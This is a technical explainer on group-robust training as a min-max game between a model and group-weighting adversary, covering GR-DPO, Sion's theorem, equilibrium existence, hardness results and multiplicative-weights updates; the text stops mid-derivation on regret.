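# Group-robust training as a zero-sum game, and how the adversary's influence is limited

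## What game is being played when a model is trained for its worst-off group?

Group-robust training fits a machine-learning model to data that fall into known groups, such as people from different countries or questions on different subjects. It lowers the error on whichever group the model serves worst, whereas ordinary training lowers the average error over all the data. Researchers often write this as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the model and an adversary picks how heavily each group's error counts. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies this game to language models that learn from human preferences. It also describes a version in which fixed reference weights and a trade-off parameter together limit the adversary's influence.

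### Group losses and the average

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on an example, and training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to make it small. Suppose the data fall into K groups. The group loss L_g(θ) is the model's expected loss on the data of group g, where g runs from 1 to K. Average training minimises a weighted sum,

p_1 L_1(θ) + p_2 L_2(θ) + … + p_K L_K(θ),

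in which p_g is normally group g's share of the data. A group with 2 percent of the data has a weight of 0.02, so a model can fail that group badly while the sum hardly moves.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of bird photographs on new backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard image classifier reached 97.3 percent average accuracy on test pictures but 60.0 percent in its worst group. It had fitted the training pictures almost perfectly in every group, so the gap appeared only on new pictures. When a strong penalty kept the network from memorising everything, the gap appeared on the training pictures too, with 97.6 percent accuracy on average and 35.7 percent in the worst group.

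Human preferences average out in a similar way. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which learn to score answers as human judges would. It showed that a single reward model fitted to the pooled judgments of several populations approaches a mixture of their preferences, weighted by each population's share. The paper's lower bound on the resulting error for a population grows as that population's share shrinks and as its tastes become more distinctive. In an experiment with film reviews, a majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. The trained language model wrote very positive text and ignored brevity.

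The average is still a sensible target when a gain for one group can make up for a loss to another and the groups will appear among future users in the same proportions as in the training data. Group-robust training is for cases where either condition fails.

A model with a single parameter θ and two groups is enough to show the conflict. Let group A have the loss θ² and group B the loss (1−θ)². A does best at θ = 0 and B at θ = 1, so no setting suits both. If A supplies 80 percent of the data and B 20 percent, average training minimises

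0.8 θ² + 0.2 (1−θ)².

The slope of this expression is 1.6θ − 0.4(1−θ), which is zero at θ = 0.2. Group A then has a loss of 0.04 and group B a loss of 0.64, sixteen times as much. Worst-group training instead minimises the larger of the two losses. When θ is below 0.5, the larger loss is B's, which falls as θ rises. Above 0.5 it is A's, which increases with θ. The larger loss is therefore smallest at θ = 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.25.

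| Training | θ | Loss of A | Loss of B | Average (0.8 and 0.2) | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Worst-group | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| On B alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |

Protecting B raises the average loss from 0.16 to 0.25, and the increase comes entirely from A. Worst-group training differs from training only on the group that is currently worst, which would push θ to 1 and leave A with a larger loss than B ever had, as the last row shows.

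### From the largest loss to a second player

Worst-group training means choosing θ to minimise max_g L_g(θ), the largest of the K group losses. In this form, θ is the only choice. The problem becomes a game when we treat the maximum over groups as a second player's choice.

Hold θ fixed. The group losses are then just K numbers; call the largest of them M. Now let a second player divide one unit of weight among the groups. Its move is a list of group weights α = (α_1, …, α_K), none of them negative, that sum to 1. The set of all such lists is the simplex. For two groups it is a line segment and for three a triangle, and each corner stands for putting the whole unit on a single group. The weighted loss is

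Σ_g α_g L_g(θ).

This sum can never exceed M. Every L_g(θ) is at most M, so the sum is at most Σ_g α_g M, and that equals M because the weights add up to 1. The sum can also reach M: the second player need only put the whole unit on a group whose loss is M. Hence

max_g L_g(θ) = max over α of Σ_g α_g L_g(θ).

The weighted loss is linear in α, and a linear function on a simplex always reaches its maximum at a corner. In the running example at θ = 0.2, a weight of a on group A and 1−a on group B gives 0.04a + 0.64(1−a), or 0.64 − 0.6a, which is highest at the corner a = 0, where it equals 0.64. At θ = 0.5 the two groups' losses are equal, so every a gives 0.25 and the corners tie with every other point.

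Because the equality holds for every θ, minimising the left side over θ is the same as minimising the right side:

min over θ, max over α, of Σ_g α_g L_g(θ).

Training a model for its worst-off group is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The players are the policy, the usual name in this literature for a model that chooses outputs, and an adversary. The policy chooses θ and the adversary chooses α. The payoff for each pair of choices is the weighted loss, which the policy minimizes and the adversary maximizes.

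A best response is a player's best move against a given move by the other player. The adversary's best response to any θ is to put all the weight on the group with the largest loss. In the running example, the policy's best response to weights a and 1−a is θ = 1−a. Average training is the policy's best response to an adversary whose weights are fixed at 0.8 and 0.2.

Once the adversary can move, θ = 0.2 is a poor choice, because the adversary responds by putting all the weight on B. If the policy then plays its best response, θ = 1, the adversary shifts all the weight to A and gets a payoff of 1. At θ = 0.5, the adversary can't raise its payoff by shifting weight. An equilibrium is a pair of moves where neither player can gain by changing only its own move. Whether such a game has one depends on the shape of the losses.

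The rewriting is useful in practice because, for fixed α, the policy's objective is an ordinary weighted loss that standard training methods can handle. Training can also adjust α gradually instead of switching abruptly between groups.

The weights α also give worst-group training a second meaning, which is where Sagawa and colleagues start. Each α describes a possible future population that mixes the known groups in some proportion, and the largest group loss is the worst expected loss over all those populations. In the example, the model at θ = 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.16 when 80 percent of cases come from A, 0.34 when the cases split evenly, and 0.64 when they all come from B. The model at θ = 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25 in every one of these populations. The guarantee covers only changes in the groups' proportions, so it no longer applies if the cases within group B change.

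The adversary in this game is a set of K weights, one per group, and a rule for updating them. The person who trains the model writes both into the training objective. In some areas of machine learning, "adversary" instead means an attacker who tampers with inputs, or a second neural network that trains against the first. The adversary here cannot alter examples, fabricate losses or change what a group prefers. When Ramesh and colleagues trained on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, the adversary could set only five weights at any point in training.

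The game is zero-sum between the policy and the adversary, because the policy minimizes the same weighted loss that the adversary maximizes. It is not zero-sum between groups A and B, whose losses add up to 0.68 at θ = 0.2 but 0.50 at θ = 0.5. In many real problems, a better model lowers every group's loss at once.

### Preference pairs and the GR-DPO objective

Everything so far works with any loss. For language models that learn from human judgments, a common choice is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt x, an answer y_w that a human labeller preferred, and an answer y_l that the labeller rejected.

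The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the probability of a labeller preferring y_w to y_l is

σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap widens. The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to the pairs, then trains the language model for high reward while keeping it close to a reference model π_ref, usually the same language model before preference training. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A large β heavily penalizes departures from π_ref.

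This second stage has an exact solution. The best policy for a reward r gives each answer the probability

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The factor Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes it very costly to estimate. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

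The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the language models can compute. Write π_θ for the model in training, and let

h_θ = log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

This quantity measures how much further the model has moved towards the preferred answer than towards the other one, relative to the reference model. The DPO loss is the average of −log σ(β h_θ) over the preference pairs. DPO needs no separate reward model and doesn't have to sample answers during training.

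When the model still equals the reference model, h_θ is 0 and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, h_θ rises to log 4, about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. DPO already gives some pairs more weight than others, because a pair changes the parameters more when the model ranks its two answers in the wrong order. But this weighting doesn't consider which group a pair comes from.

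Ramesh and colleagues add that missing level. They split the preference pairs into one dataset D_g for each group and use the DPO loss on D_g as the group loss. Putting these losses into the game gives group-robust DPO, or GR-DPO:

min over θ, max over α, of Σ_g α_g L_DPO(θ; D_g).

They also attach a description of the group to each prompt. The same survey question can then carry the label of Egypt or of Japan, and the model may learn a different answer for each. The bird classifiers, by contrast, never see a group label at test time. Adding labels also changes the source of the conflict between groups. A model of unlimited capacity could in principle serve every labelled group perfectly, so the groups compete only because they share parameters, some supply fewer pairs, and some preferences are harder to learn. In the five-country data, Japan has 712 examples and China 309, so a plain average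 over examples gives Japan more than twice China's weight.

If training starts from the reference model, every group's loss is log 2 at the first step, so every choice of α gives the adversary the same payoff. The choice affects the payoff only once the model learns some groups' preferences faster than others'.

The maximum over groups could in principle go into the stage where RLHF maximises reward instead. Ramesh and colleagues examined that option and found that the formula for the best policy stays the same, because it already gives the best distribution of answers for each labelled prompt separately, and so for all groups at once. They conclude that robustness in either stage leads to GR-DPO, but their proof keeps the maximum over groups in the preference loss in both cases. With a plain sum there, the same steps would give ordinary DPO, so the robustness comes from the comparison with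 human judgments in that loss.

The same construction works with other losses. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO designed to overfit less, penalises the squared distance between h_θ and the fixed target 1/(2β). Using that penalty as the group loss gives GR-IPO.

### From group shifts to reasoning, and a clash of names

The game predates its use on language-model preferences. Its general form is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest loss of any group. Sagawa and colleagues made group DRO practical for large neural networks in 2019, and they credit the setting to earlier work by Hu and colleagues (2018) and Oren and colleagues (2019).

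Two lines of work applied the idea to preference data in 2024. Chakraborty and colleagues learned a separate reward model for each population, then trained a policy to maximise the lowest of the populations' rewards. GR-DPO is designed for the same kind of fairness but uses no reward model.

Two papers from 2026 apply the game to reinforcement learning for reasoning, where a model earns rewards for correct answers to problems in mathematics or logic. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) treats each task as a group. The policy maximises reward instead of minimising loss, so the adversary tries to minimise reward by moving weight to the task where it is lowest. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups problems by the model's recent success rate, so a problem can change groups as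 the model improves.

Both of these papers build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. For each question, the model produces a batch of answers, 64 in that paper's training runs. The algorithm scores each answer, subtracts the batch's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, so it rewards answers that score above the mean. The name causes confusion because "group" here means the batch of answers to one question, not a population or a task. The algorithm also has no adversary.

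A few months later, Ramesh and colleagues also abbreviated their method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, as GRPO. Panaganti and colleagues use both kinds of group in one system and had to add a remark to distinguish them. The group-robust methods can be called GR-DPO and GR-IPO without ambiguity, which leaves GRPO for the algorithm of Shao and colleagues.

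## When does the game have a stable solution?

In the two-group example, the adversary gains nothing by shifting weight once the policy plays θ = 0.5. A stable solution also needs weights that give the policy no reason to move. Write F(θ, α) for the weighted loss Σ_g α_g L_g(θ). An equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair (θ*, α*) such that

F(θ*, α) ≤ F(θ*, α*) ≤ F(θ, α*)

for every α in the simplex and every θ open to the policy. The left inequality means that no other weights would raise the loss of the model θ*. The right one means that no other model has a lower loss under the weights α*.

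Worst-group training is a min-max problem, in which the policy commits to a model and the adversary responds. In the max-min problem the adversary commits to weights and the policy responds. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so max-min cannot exceed min-max. To see why, take any model θ′ and any weights α′:

min over θ of F(θ, α′) ≤ F(θ′, α′) ≤ max over α of F(θ′, α).

The left end is at most the right end for every α′ and θ′. The largest possible left end is max-min and the smallest possible right end is min-max, so max-min is at most min-max.

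An equilibrium forces the two to be equal, because

min-max ≤ max over α of F(θ*, α) = F(θ*, α*) = min over θ of F(θ, α*) ≤ max-min.

The min-max value is also at least the max-min value, so every term in this chain is equal, and θ* therefore minimises the largest group loss. Conversely, if the min-max and max-min values are equal, an equilibrium exists only if some model reaches the min-max value and some weights reach the max-min value.

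The game in the running example has a stable solution because its max-min and min-max values are equal. If the adversary sets the weights to a and 1−a, the policy's best response is θ = 1−a, which leaves a weighted loss of a(1−a)² + (1−a)a² = a(1−a). The adversary maximizes this loss by choosing a = 0.5, so the max-min value is 0.25, the same as the min-max value.

### What the minimax theorems require

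John von Neumann proved the original minimax theorem in 1928. In his game, each player has a finite list of actions and chooses a probability for each one, so both players' sets of moves are simplexes. If x and y are the two lists of probabilities and A is the table of payoffs, the expected payoff is xᵀAy, which is linear in each player's move when the other's is fixed, so min-max equals max-min. A continuous payoff also reaches its maximum and minimum on a simplex, so an equilibrium always exists.

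The adversary's side of the group game fits this description, but the policy's side doesn't. The parameters θ are not probabilities, and the loss is rarely linear in them. Maurice Sion's theorem of 1958 is more general. Applied to this game, its conditions are:

- The policy's set of moves, Θ, is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.
- The adversary's set is convex and compact. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, compact means closed and bounded.
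- For every fixed θ, the payoff is upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in α.
- For every fixed α, the payoff is lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in θ.

The two kinds of semicontinuity are weak forms of continuity, and every continuous function has both. A function is quasi-convex if, along any line segment, it never rises above the larger of its two end values. Quasi-concave is the mirror image. The conclusion is

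inf over θ, max over α, of F(θ, α) = max over α, inf over θ, of F(θ, α).

Here "inf" stands for the infimum, the greatest lower bound, which a function may approach without ever reaching.

The theorem's conditions on the adversary always hold, because the simplex is convex, closed and bounded and the payoff is linear in α. Whether the remaining conditions hold depends on how the losses vary with θ. Convex group losses are enough, because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex. The theorem doesn't require Θ to be bounded, but if Θ is unbounded, there may be no θ that attains the infimum.

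### Log-linear policies and a missing bound

Ramesh and colleagues use Sion's theorem to argue that GR-DPO has an equilibrium for a restricted kind of language model. Suppose that training changes only the final layer. The rest of the network turns each prompt and answer into a fixed list of numbers φ(x, y), called features, and the policy is

π_θ(y|x) = exp(θ·φ(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(θ·φ(x, y′)).

This is a log-linear policy. Ramesh and colleagues also assume a uniform reference policy, which gives every answer to a prompt the same probability. The reference probabilities then cancel in h_θ, the quantity inside the DPO loss. The denominator above is the same for both answers, so it cancels too. What remains is h_θ = θ·d, where d = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l) is the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer. The DPO loss on the pair becomes

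log(1 + e^(−β θ·d)).

The function log(1 + e^(−z)) is convex because its second derivative, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is always positive. Replacing z with a linear function of θ preserves convexity, and so does averaging over pairs. The payoff is therefore convex in θ, and it is linear in α. From this, they conclude in Proposition 1 that a Nash equilibrium exists, which in a zero-sum game is the same as a saddle point.

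The loss is still convex if the uniform reference policy is replaced with any other fixed one, because h_θ then becomes θ·d − c, where c is a constant for each pair. This matters because the reference model in the language-model experiments is a fine-tuned model, which is far from uniform. The convexity argument does require training only the final layer, because the features depend on the parameters if the inner layers change as well.

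Proposition 1 has a gap even for log-linear policies. It asks only that Θ be convex, and Sion's theorem then gives equal values. An equilibrium also needs a θ that attains the minimum. Take a single parameter, β = 1 and two groups, with d = 1 for every pair in group A and d = 2 for every pair in group B. The group losses are

L_A = log(1 + e^(−θ)) and L_B = log(1 + e^(−2θ)).

For positive θ, group A has the larger loss, which falls from 0.693 at θ = 0 to about 0.0067 at θ = 5 and about 0.000045 at θ = 10. It approaches 0 but never reaches it. Both sides of Sion's equation equal 0, as the theorem implies. Yet whatever the weights, the policy can always lower its loss by increasing θ. No θ is a best response to any choice of weights, so the game has no equilibrium.

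The same thing happens whenever the preferences are perfectly separable, meaning that a single direction v gives v·d > 0 for every pair in every group. Moving ever further along v drives all the losses towards zero. Such a direction always exists when the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires θ to have at least as many entries as there are pairs. This is realistic for large models trained on small preference datasets.

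In an appendix on IPO, Ramesh and colleagues themselves describe the cause. Datasets often record a single comparison for each prompt. Taken literally, that comparison implies that labellers always prefer the winning answer. The Bradley–Terry model can match a probability of 1 only with an infinite gap in reward, so the rejected answer's probability falls to zero relative to the preferred one, however large β is. Disagreement in the data prevents this. If three labellers in four prefer the same answer and d = 1, the loss is

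0.75 log(1 + e^(−θ)) + 0.25 log(1 + e^θ),

which has its minimum at θ = log 3, or about 1.10. There the policy gives the preferred answer a 75 percent chance of winning the comparison, which matches the labellers.

Proposition 1 is correct if Θ is closed and bounded, because a continuous function always attains its minimum on such a set. For example, if the policy must keep θ between −5 and 5, it plays θ = 5, the adversary puts all its weight on group A, and neither can do better. Ramesh and colleagues assume a bound on the size of θ in Proposition 3 and Lemma 5, which concern the training algorithm. But for separable data the bound also determines where the equilibrium lies, so raising the limit from 5 to 10 moves it to θ = 10. A penalty on large parameters would also create an equilibrium, and its position would depend on the strength of the penalty.

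GR-IPO doesn't need the bound when the policy is log-linear. Its squared penalty gives θ·d a finite target, and overshooting the target is penalized as much as falling short. As θ moves in any direction that changes some pair's score, that pair's loss eventually grows without limit. Directions that change no pair's score leave all the losses unchanged. Some finite θ therefore attains the minimum.

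For GR-DPO, the lack of an equilibrium has little effect on the loss. Sion's equality guarantees a near-equilibrium for any tolerance, and at θ = 10 in the example, neither player could gain more than 0.00005 by changing strategy. In practice, though, the parameters do not settle at any finite value, so the policy drifts towards certainty on every pair for as long as training continues.

### What the equilibrium weights mean

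When an equilibrium exists, its weights fall only on groups that tie for the largest loss. Let M be the largest group loss at θ*. The adversary's payoff must equal M, since otherwise it could gain by moving to a corner of the simplex. Hence

Σ_g α*_g (M − L_g(θ*)) = 0.

No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero, and any group whose loss is below M has a weight of zero.

The policy's half of the definition means that the robust model θ* minimises the ordinary weighted loss with the weights fixed at α*. A developer who knew α* in advance could therefore drop the adversary and train on reweighted data. This gives the robust model if the weighted loss has a single minimum. If there are several minima, some may leave one group much worse off, and the weights alone are not enough to distinguish them from the robust model.

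Both conditions hold in the running example with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The weighted loss, 0.5θ² + 0.5(1−θ)², has its only minimum at θ = 0.5. Both groups have a loss of 0.25 there, so the weighted loss is 0.25 whatever weights the adversary chooses, and it gains nothing by changing them. The solution does not depend on the groups' 80 and 20 percent shares of the data.

The division of weight among tied groups depends on the slopes of their losses, because the weighted slopes must sum to zero at a minimum in the interior of Θ. At θ = 0.5, A's loss has slope 1 and B's has slope −1, so the two groups get equal weight. If B's loss were 4(1−θ)² instead, the two losses would tie at θ = 2/3, where each is 4/9. The slopes there would be 4/3 for A and −8/3 for B, so A would need a weight of 2/3 and B a weight of 1/3.

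Group B's loss is harder to keep down, but B ends up with the smaller weight. Equilibrium weights measure the rate at which a small change in the model trades one group's loss for another's, so they don't rank the groups by need. Near θ = 2/3, raising θ slightly increases A's loss by half as much as it reduces B's.

If we treat the equilibrium weights as the groups' shares of a population, they give the mixture whose best possible model has the highest expected loss. In the running example, this is the even mixture, because a(1−a) is largest at a = 0.5.

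### Models with non-convex losses

A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so Sion's theorem doesn't cover networks whose inner layers change during training. An example with two models shows what can go wrong. Model 1 has a loss of 1 on group A and 0 on group B, and model 2 has the reverse.

Whichever model the policy picks, one group has a loss of 1, so min-max is 1. If the adversary moves first and puts weights a and 1−a on groups A and B, model 1 has a weighted loss of a and model 2 has a weighted loss of 1−a. The policy picks the model with the lower loss, so the adversary's best choice is a = 0.5, and max-min is 0.5. The two values differ, so no equilibrium exists. If all the weight is on A, the policy plays model 2. The adversary then moves the weight to B, the policy switches to model 1, the adversary moves the weight back to A, and the cycle repeats.

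Randomising between the two models restores the equality of min-max and max-min. If the policy plays model 1 with probability p, the expected losses are p for group A and 1−p for group B. At p = 0.5 both are 0.5, which matches max-min. This is von Neumann's game again, because the policy now chooses probabilities and its expected loss is linear in them.

For users, the meaning of the value 0.5 depends on when the model is drawn. If a developer draws one model and deploys it, one of the groups still has a loss of 1. If the system draws a new model for each request, both groups have an average loss of 0.5. With convex losses, randomising is unnecessary, because a model with the average parameters has a loss no higher than the average of the losses. In the running example, a coin toss between θ = 0 and θ = 1 gives each group an expected loss of 0.5, while the single model θ = 0.5 gives 0.25.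 For neural networks, the loss of the averaged model can be higher or lower than the average of the losses.

The failure can also occur with more than two models. For example, let θ take any value from 0 to 1, with L_A = 1 − θ² and L_B = 1 − (1−θ)².

| θ | Loss of A | Loss of B | Largest loss | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.9375 | 0.4375 | 0.9375 | 0.6875 |
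| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.4375 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 | 0.6875 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The robust model is θ = 0.5, with a largest loss of 0.75. Under equal weights the slope there is zero, but the last column shows that θ = 0.5 is the worst response to those weights. For any a, the weighted loss curves downwards, so its minimum lies at θ = 0 or θ = 1, and no fixed reweighting of the data would make weighted training produce the robust model. Max-min is 0.5, and randomising evenly between θ = 0 and θ = 1 gives each group an expected loss of 0.5, which is lower than the largest loss of any single model in the family.

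Each group's loss in this example is quasi-convex, because A's only falls and B's only rises as θ increases. But their weighted sum has two valleys, so it is not quasi-convex. Sion's condition must hold for the weighted sum at every α, so checking each group's loss separately is not enough.

Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that if the payoff is continuous and both players' sets of moves are closed and bounded, an equilibrium always exists when the players can randomise over their moves (cited in Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019, *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*). In the group game, only the policy needs to be randomised, because the payoff is linear in α and a random choice of weights therefore has the same effect as its average.

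An equilibrium distribution over neural networks could in principle involve infinitely many of them. Jin and colleagues show that a finite number of models can come as close to equilibrium as desired, and that the number sufficient depends on the dimension of the adversary's move, not on the size of the network. For the game with K groups, a geometric argument shows that an exact solution needs at most K models. Each model can be treated as a point whose K coordinates are its group losses. All best responses to α* lie on a flat surface of K−1 dimensions, and any average of points on such a surface is also an average of at most K of them. An exact randomised solution for five countries would therefore need at most five models, though finding them is still a non-convex problem and running them takes more compute than running one.

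### Local solutions and computational hardness

A game without an equilibrium can still have a robust model, such as θ = 0.5 in the table. Jin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing simultaneous games from sequential ones. An equilibrium is the natural solution when both players move at once. Worst-group training is sequential because the model is chosen first, and its worst group then determines the result. The solution of the sequential game is a global minimax point, where θ minimises the largest group loss and α is a best response to θ. Such a point exists whenever the payoff is continuous and the sets of allowed θ and α are closed and bounded, even without convexity.

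The group losses can be discontinuous if the groups depend on the model. In the work of Panaganti and colleagues, a problem changes group when the model's success rate on it crosses a threshold, which may make the group losses jump.

Finding a global minimax point is much harder than proving that one exists. If every group has the same loss function, the adversary's choice makes no difference and the game reduces to ordinary minimisation. That is already NP-hard for arbitrary non-convex functions, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore look for local solutions.

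Jin and colleagues show that a game may not have even a local equilibrium, a point where neither player can gain by a small move. In their example, one player chooses x to minimise sin(x + y) and the other chooses y to maximise it. Wherever both slopes are zero, the payoff is at a peak in both x and y or at a trough in both, so one player can always gain by a small move.

They propose the local minimax point instead. The policy may take a step of size at most δ, where δ is small, and the adversary may respond within a radius that shrinks to zero as δ does. The point qualifies if no such step lowers the loss once the adversary has responded, and the adversary cannot gain by a small move of its own. In the table, θ = 0.5 with equal weights is a local minimax point but not a local equilibrium. Moving θ by a small amount t lowers the equally weighted loss by t², but the adversary can more than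 cancel this reduction by shifting a little weight towards the group that the step harmed.

Local minimax points don't always exist either. Jin and colleagues connect them to gradient descent ascent, a method in which the policy steps downhill and the adversary steps uphill. When the adversary's steps are much larger than the policy's, the stable resting points are local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where the payoff lacks curvature in the adversary's variables. The group game's payoff is linear in α, so it lacks this curvature everywhere, and we can conclude little about the game from their characterisation. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) finds that gradient methods can converge to local minimax points in the non-degenerate case but often fail in general.

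An approximate stationary point is a still weaker target. It requires only that neither player can improve by more than ε, judged to first order. For minimisation alone, gradient descent finds such a point in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². But for general min-max problems, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that finding an approximate local solution is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast method, and it includes finding Nash equilibria in general games. They also proved that any method that uses only the payoff's values and slopes can need exponentially many queries.

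Their proof relies on joint constraints, under which one player's move restricts what the other may do. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that such constraints can make a game hard to solve even when its payoff is bilinear, like von Neumann's xᵀAy. A game with von Neumann's payoff is easy to solve when each player chooses from a separate simplex.

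Under product constraints, each player's set of allowed moves does not depend on the other's move. This case was open until Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that it is also PPAD-hard when payoffs are non-convex for the minimising player and non-concave for the maximising one. They attribute the difficulty to the lack of a potential function. In minimisation, the loss measures progress because each suitable step lowers it. Gradient descent ascent generally has no such measure, which is consistent with its tendency to cycle.

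A few months later, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) showed in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that, for these payoffs, any algorithm may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension. Unlike the earlier result, theirs does not depend on unproven assumptions about PPAD. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) studies two-dimensional problems and the class CLS, which captures the difficulty of finding stationary points by gradient descent.

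The PPAD result and the exponential bound for product constraints do not apply to the group game, because they require a payoff that is non-concave in the adversary's move, and here it is linear. The game also has product constraints, since the policy's parameters never restrict which weights the adversary may choose. Bernasconi and colleagues note that, for problems that are non-convex on one side and concave on the other, known algorithms find local solutions with polynomially many queries. In the group game, the largest group loss is a natural measure of progress and takes only K loss evaluations to compute.

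At an approximate stationary point of the group game, the adversary's condition is strong. The slope of the payoff in α is the list of group losses, so the weighted loss must be within ε of the largest group loss. The policy's condition is much weaker because it constrains only the slope of the weighted loss in θ. In the table, θ = 0 with all the weight on group A meets both conditions exactly, since A's loss, 1 − θ², is flat there, but its value of 1 is the highest in the whole family. A small perturbation would send a gradient method away from this point, but the polynomial guarantee alone doesn't rule it out.

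## How is the game played out during training?

Nobody knows the equilibrium weights before training, so the algorithm has to search for the weights and the model together. Ramesh and colleagues let the adversary and the policy take turns, each with a small step. Their Algorithm 1 begins with some model and some group weights and repeats four operations T times:

1. Draw a group g with probability N_g/N, where N_g is the number of preference pairs from group g and N is the total. Draw one pair from that group and compute the model's loss l on it.
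2. Multiply the weight of group g by exp(η_α · (N/N_g) · l), where η_α is the adversary's step size.
3. Divide all K weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move θ downhill on l. The length of the move is the gradient times η_θ · (N/N_g) · α_g, where η_θ is the policy's step size and α_g is the new weight. If θ has left the permitted set Θ, replace it with the nearest point in Θ.

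The algorithm returns the model from the last step. Operations 2 and 3 together are the rule known as multiplicative weights.

The factor N/N_g corrects for how often each group is sampled. Group g comes up in a fraction N_g/N of the steps, so multiplying by N/N_g makes its average contribution equal to its group loss. In the five-country data, which have 2,539 examples, a pair from China comes up in 12 percent of the steps and its contribution is multiplied by 8.2, while a pair from Japan comes up in 28 percent and its contribution is multiplied by 3.6. Without the factor, the adversary would respond to each group's loss multiplied by its share of the data. In the running example, the policy would then settle where 0.8θ² = 0.2(1−θ)², at θ = 1/3 instead of 1/2, and group B would have four times group A's loss.

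The paper's description of the algorithm omits a minus sign from the DPO loss, writing log σ(βh_θ) where the update needs −log σ(βh_θ). Ramesh and colleagues use the correct form in their definition of the loss and in their convergence proof. With the sign as printed, operation 2 would shrink a group's weight most when its loss was largest, and operation 4 would make the preferred answer less likely.

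Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 0.9, the step size is 1, and the adversary uses both losses in the same update. The weights become 0.5e^0.2 ≈ 0.61 and 0.5e^0.9 ≈ 1.23, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.33 and 0.67.

Algorithm 1 uses only one group per step, so its weights are noisier. If the two groups are the same size, N/N_g is 2. A draw from the low-loss group multiplies its weight by e^0.4, which raises it to 0.60 even though the other group has the higher loss. A draw from the high-loss group raises that group's weight to 0.86. Losses are never negative, so the drawn group's weight never falls in that step. The high-loss group ends up with more weight over many steps because its draws multiply its weight by a larger factor.

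### Why the weights multiply

Gradient ascent would add each group's loss to its weight and then move the result back to the nearest point of the simplex. In the example, this gives 0.15 and 0.85. Multiplicative weights is a form of mirror ascent, which measures the length of a step differently. The new weights maximise

Σ_g α_g L_g − (1/η_α) Σ_g α_g log(α_g / α_g^old)

over the simplex. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the old weights, and it derives from the entropy of the weights. The adversary therefore gains as much loss as it can while paying for every departure from its previous move. At the maximum, the slope of this expression is the same for every group, so L_g − (1/η_α) log(α_g/α_g^old) is a constant. Solving for α_g gives α_g^old · exp(η_α L_g), up to the factor that makes the weights sum to 1.

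Repeating the update adds up the exponents, so if the weights start out equal, each group's weight at any step is proportional to exp(η_α × the group's total loss so far). The adversary therefore responds to losses from the whole history of training, not just the current model's. A group that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero, because the update only multiplies weights.

### From low regret to equilibrium

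Two players who improve step by step need not reach an equilibrium, but their average moves approach one if both have low regret. Regret compares what a player got over T rounds with what its best single move would have got against the same opposing moves. Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define the two regrets as follows, where F is the weighted loss and θ_t and α_t are the moves in round t:

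R_policy = Σ_t F(θ_t, α_t) − min over θ of Σ_t F(θ, α_t)

R_adversary = max over α of Σ_t F(θ_t, α) − Σ_t F(θ_t, α_t)

When we add the two, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel:

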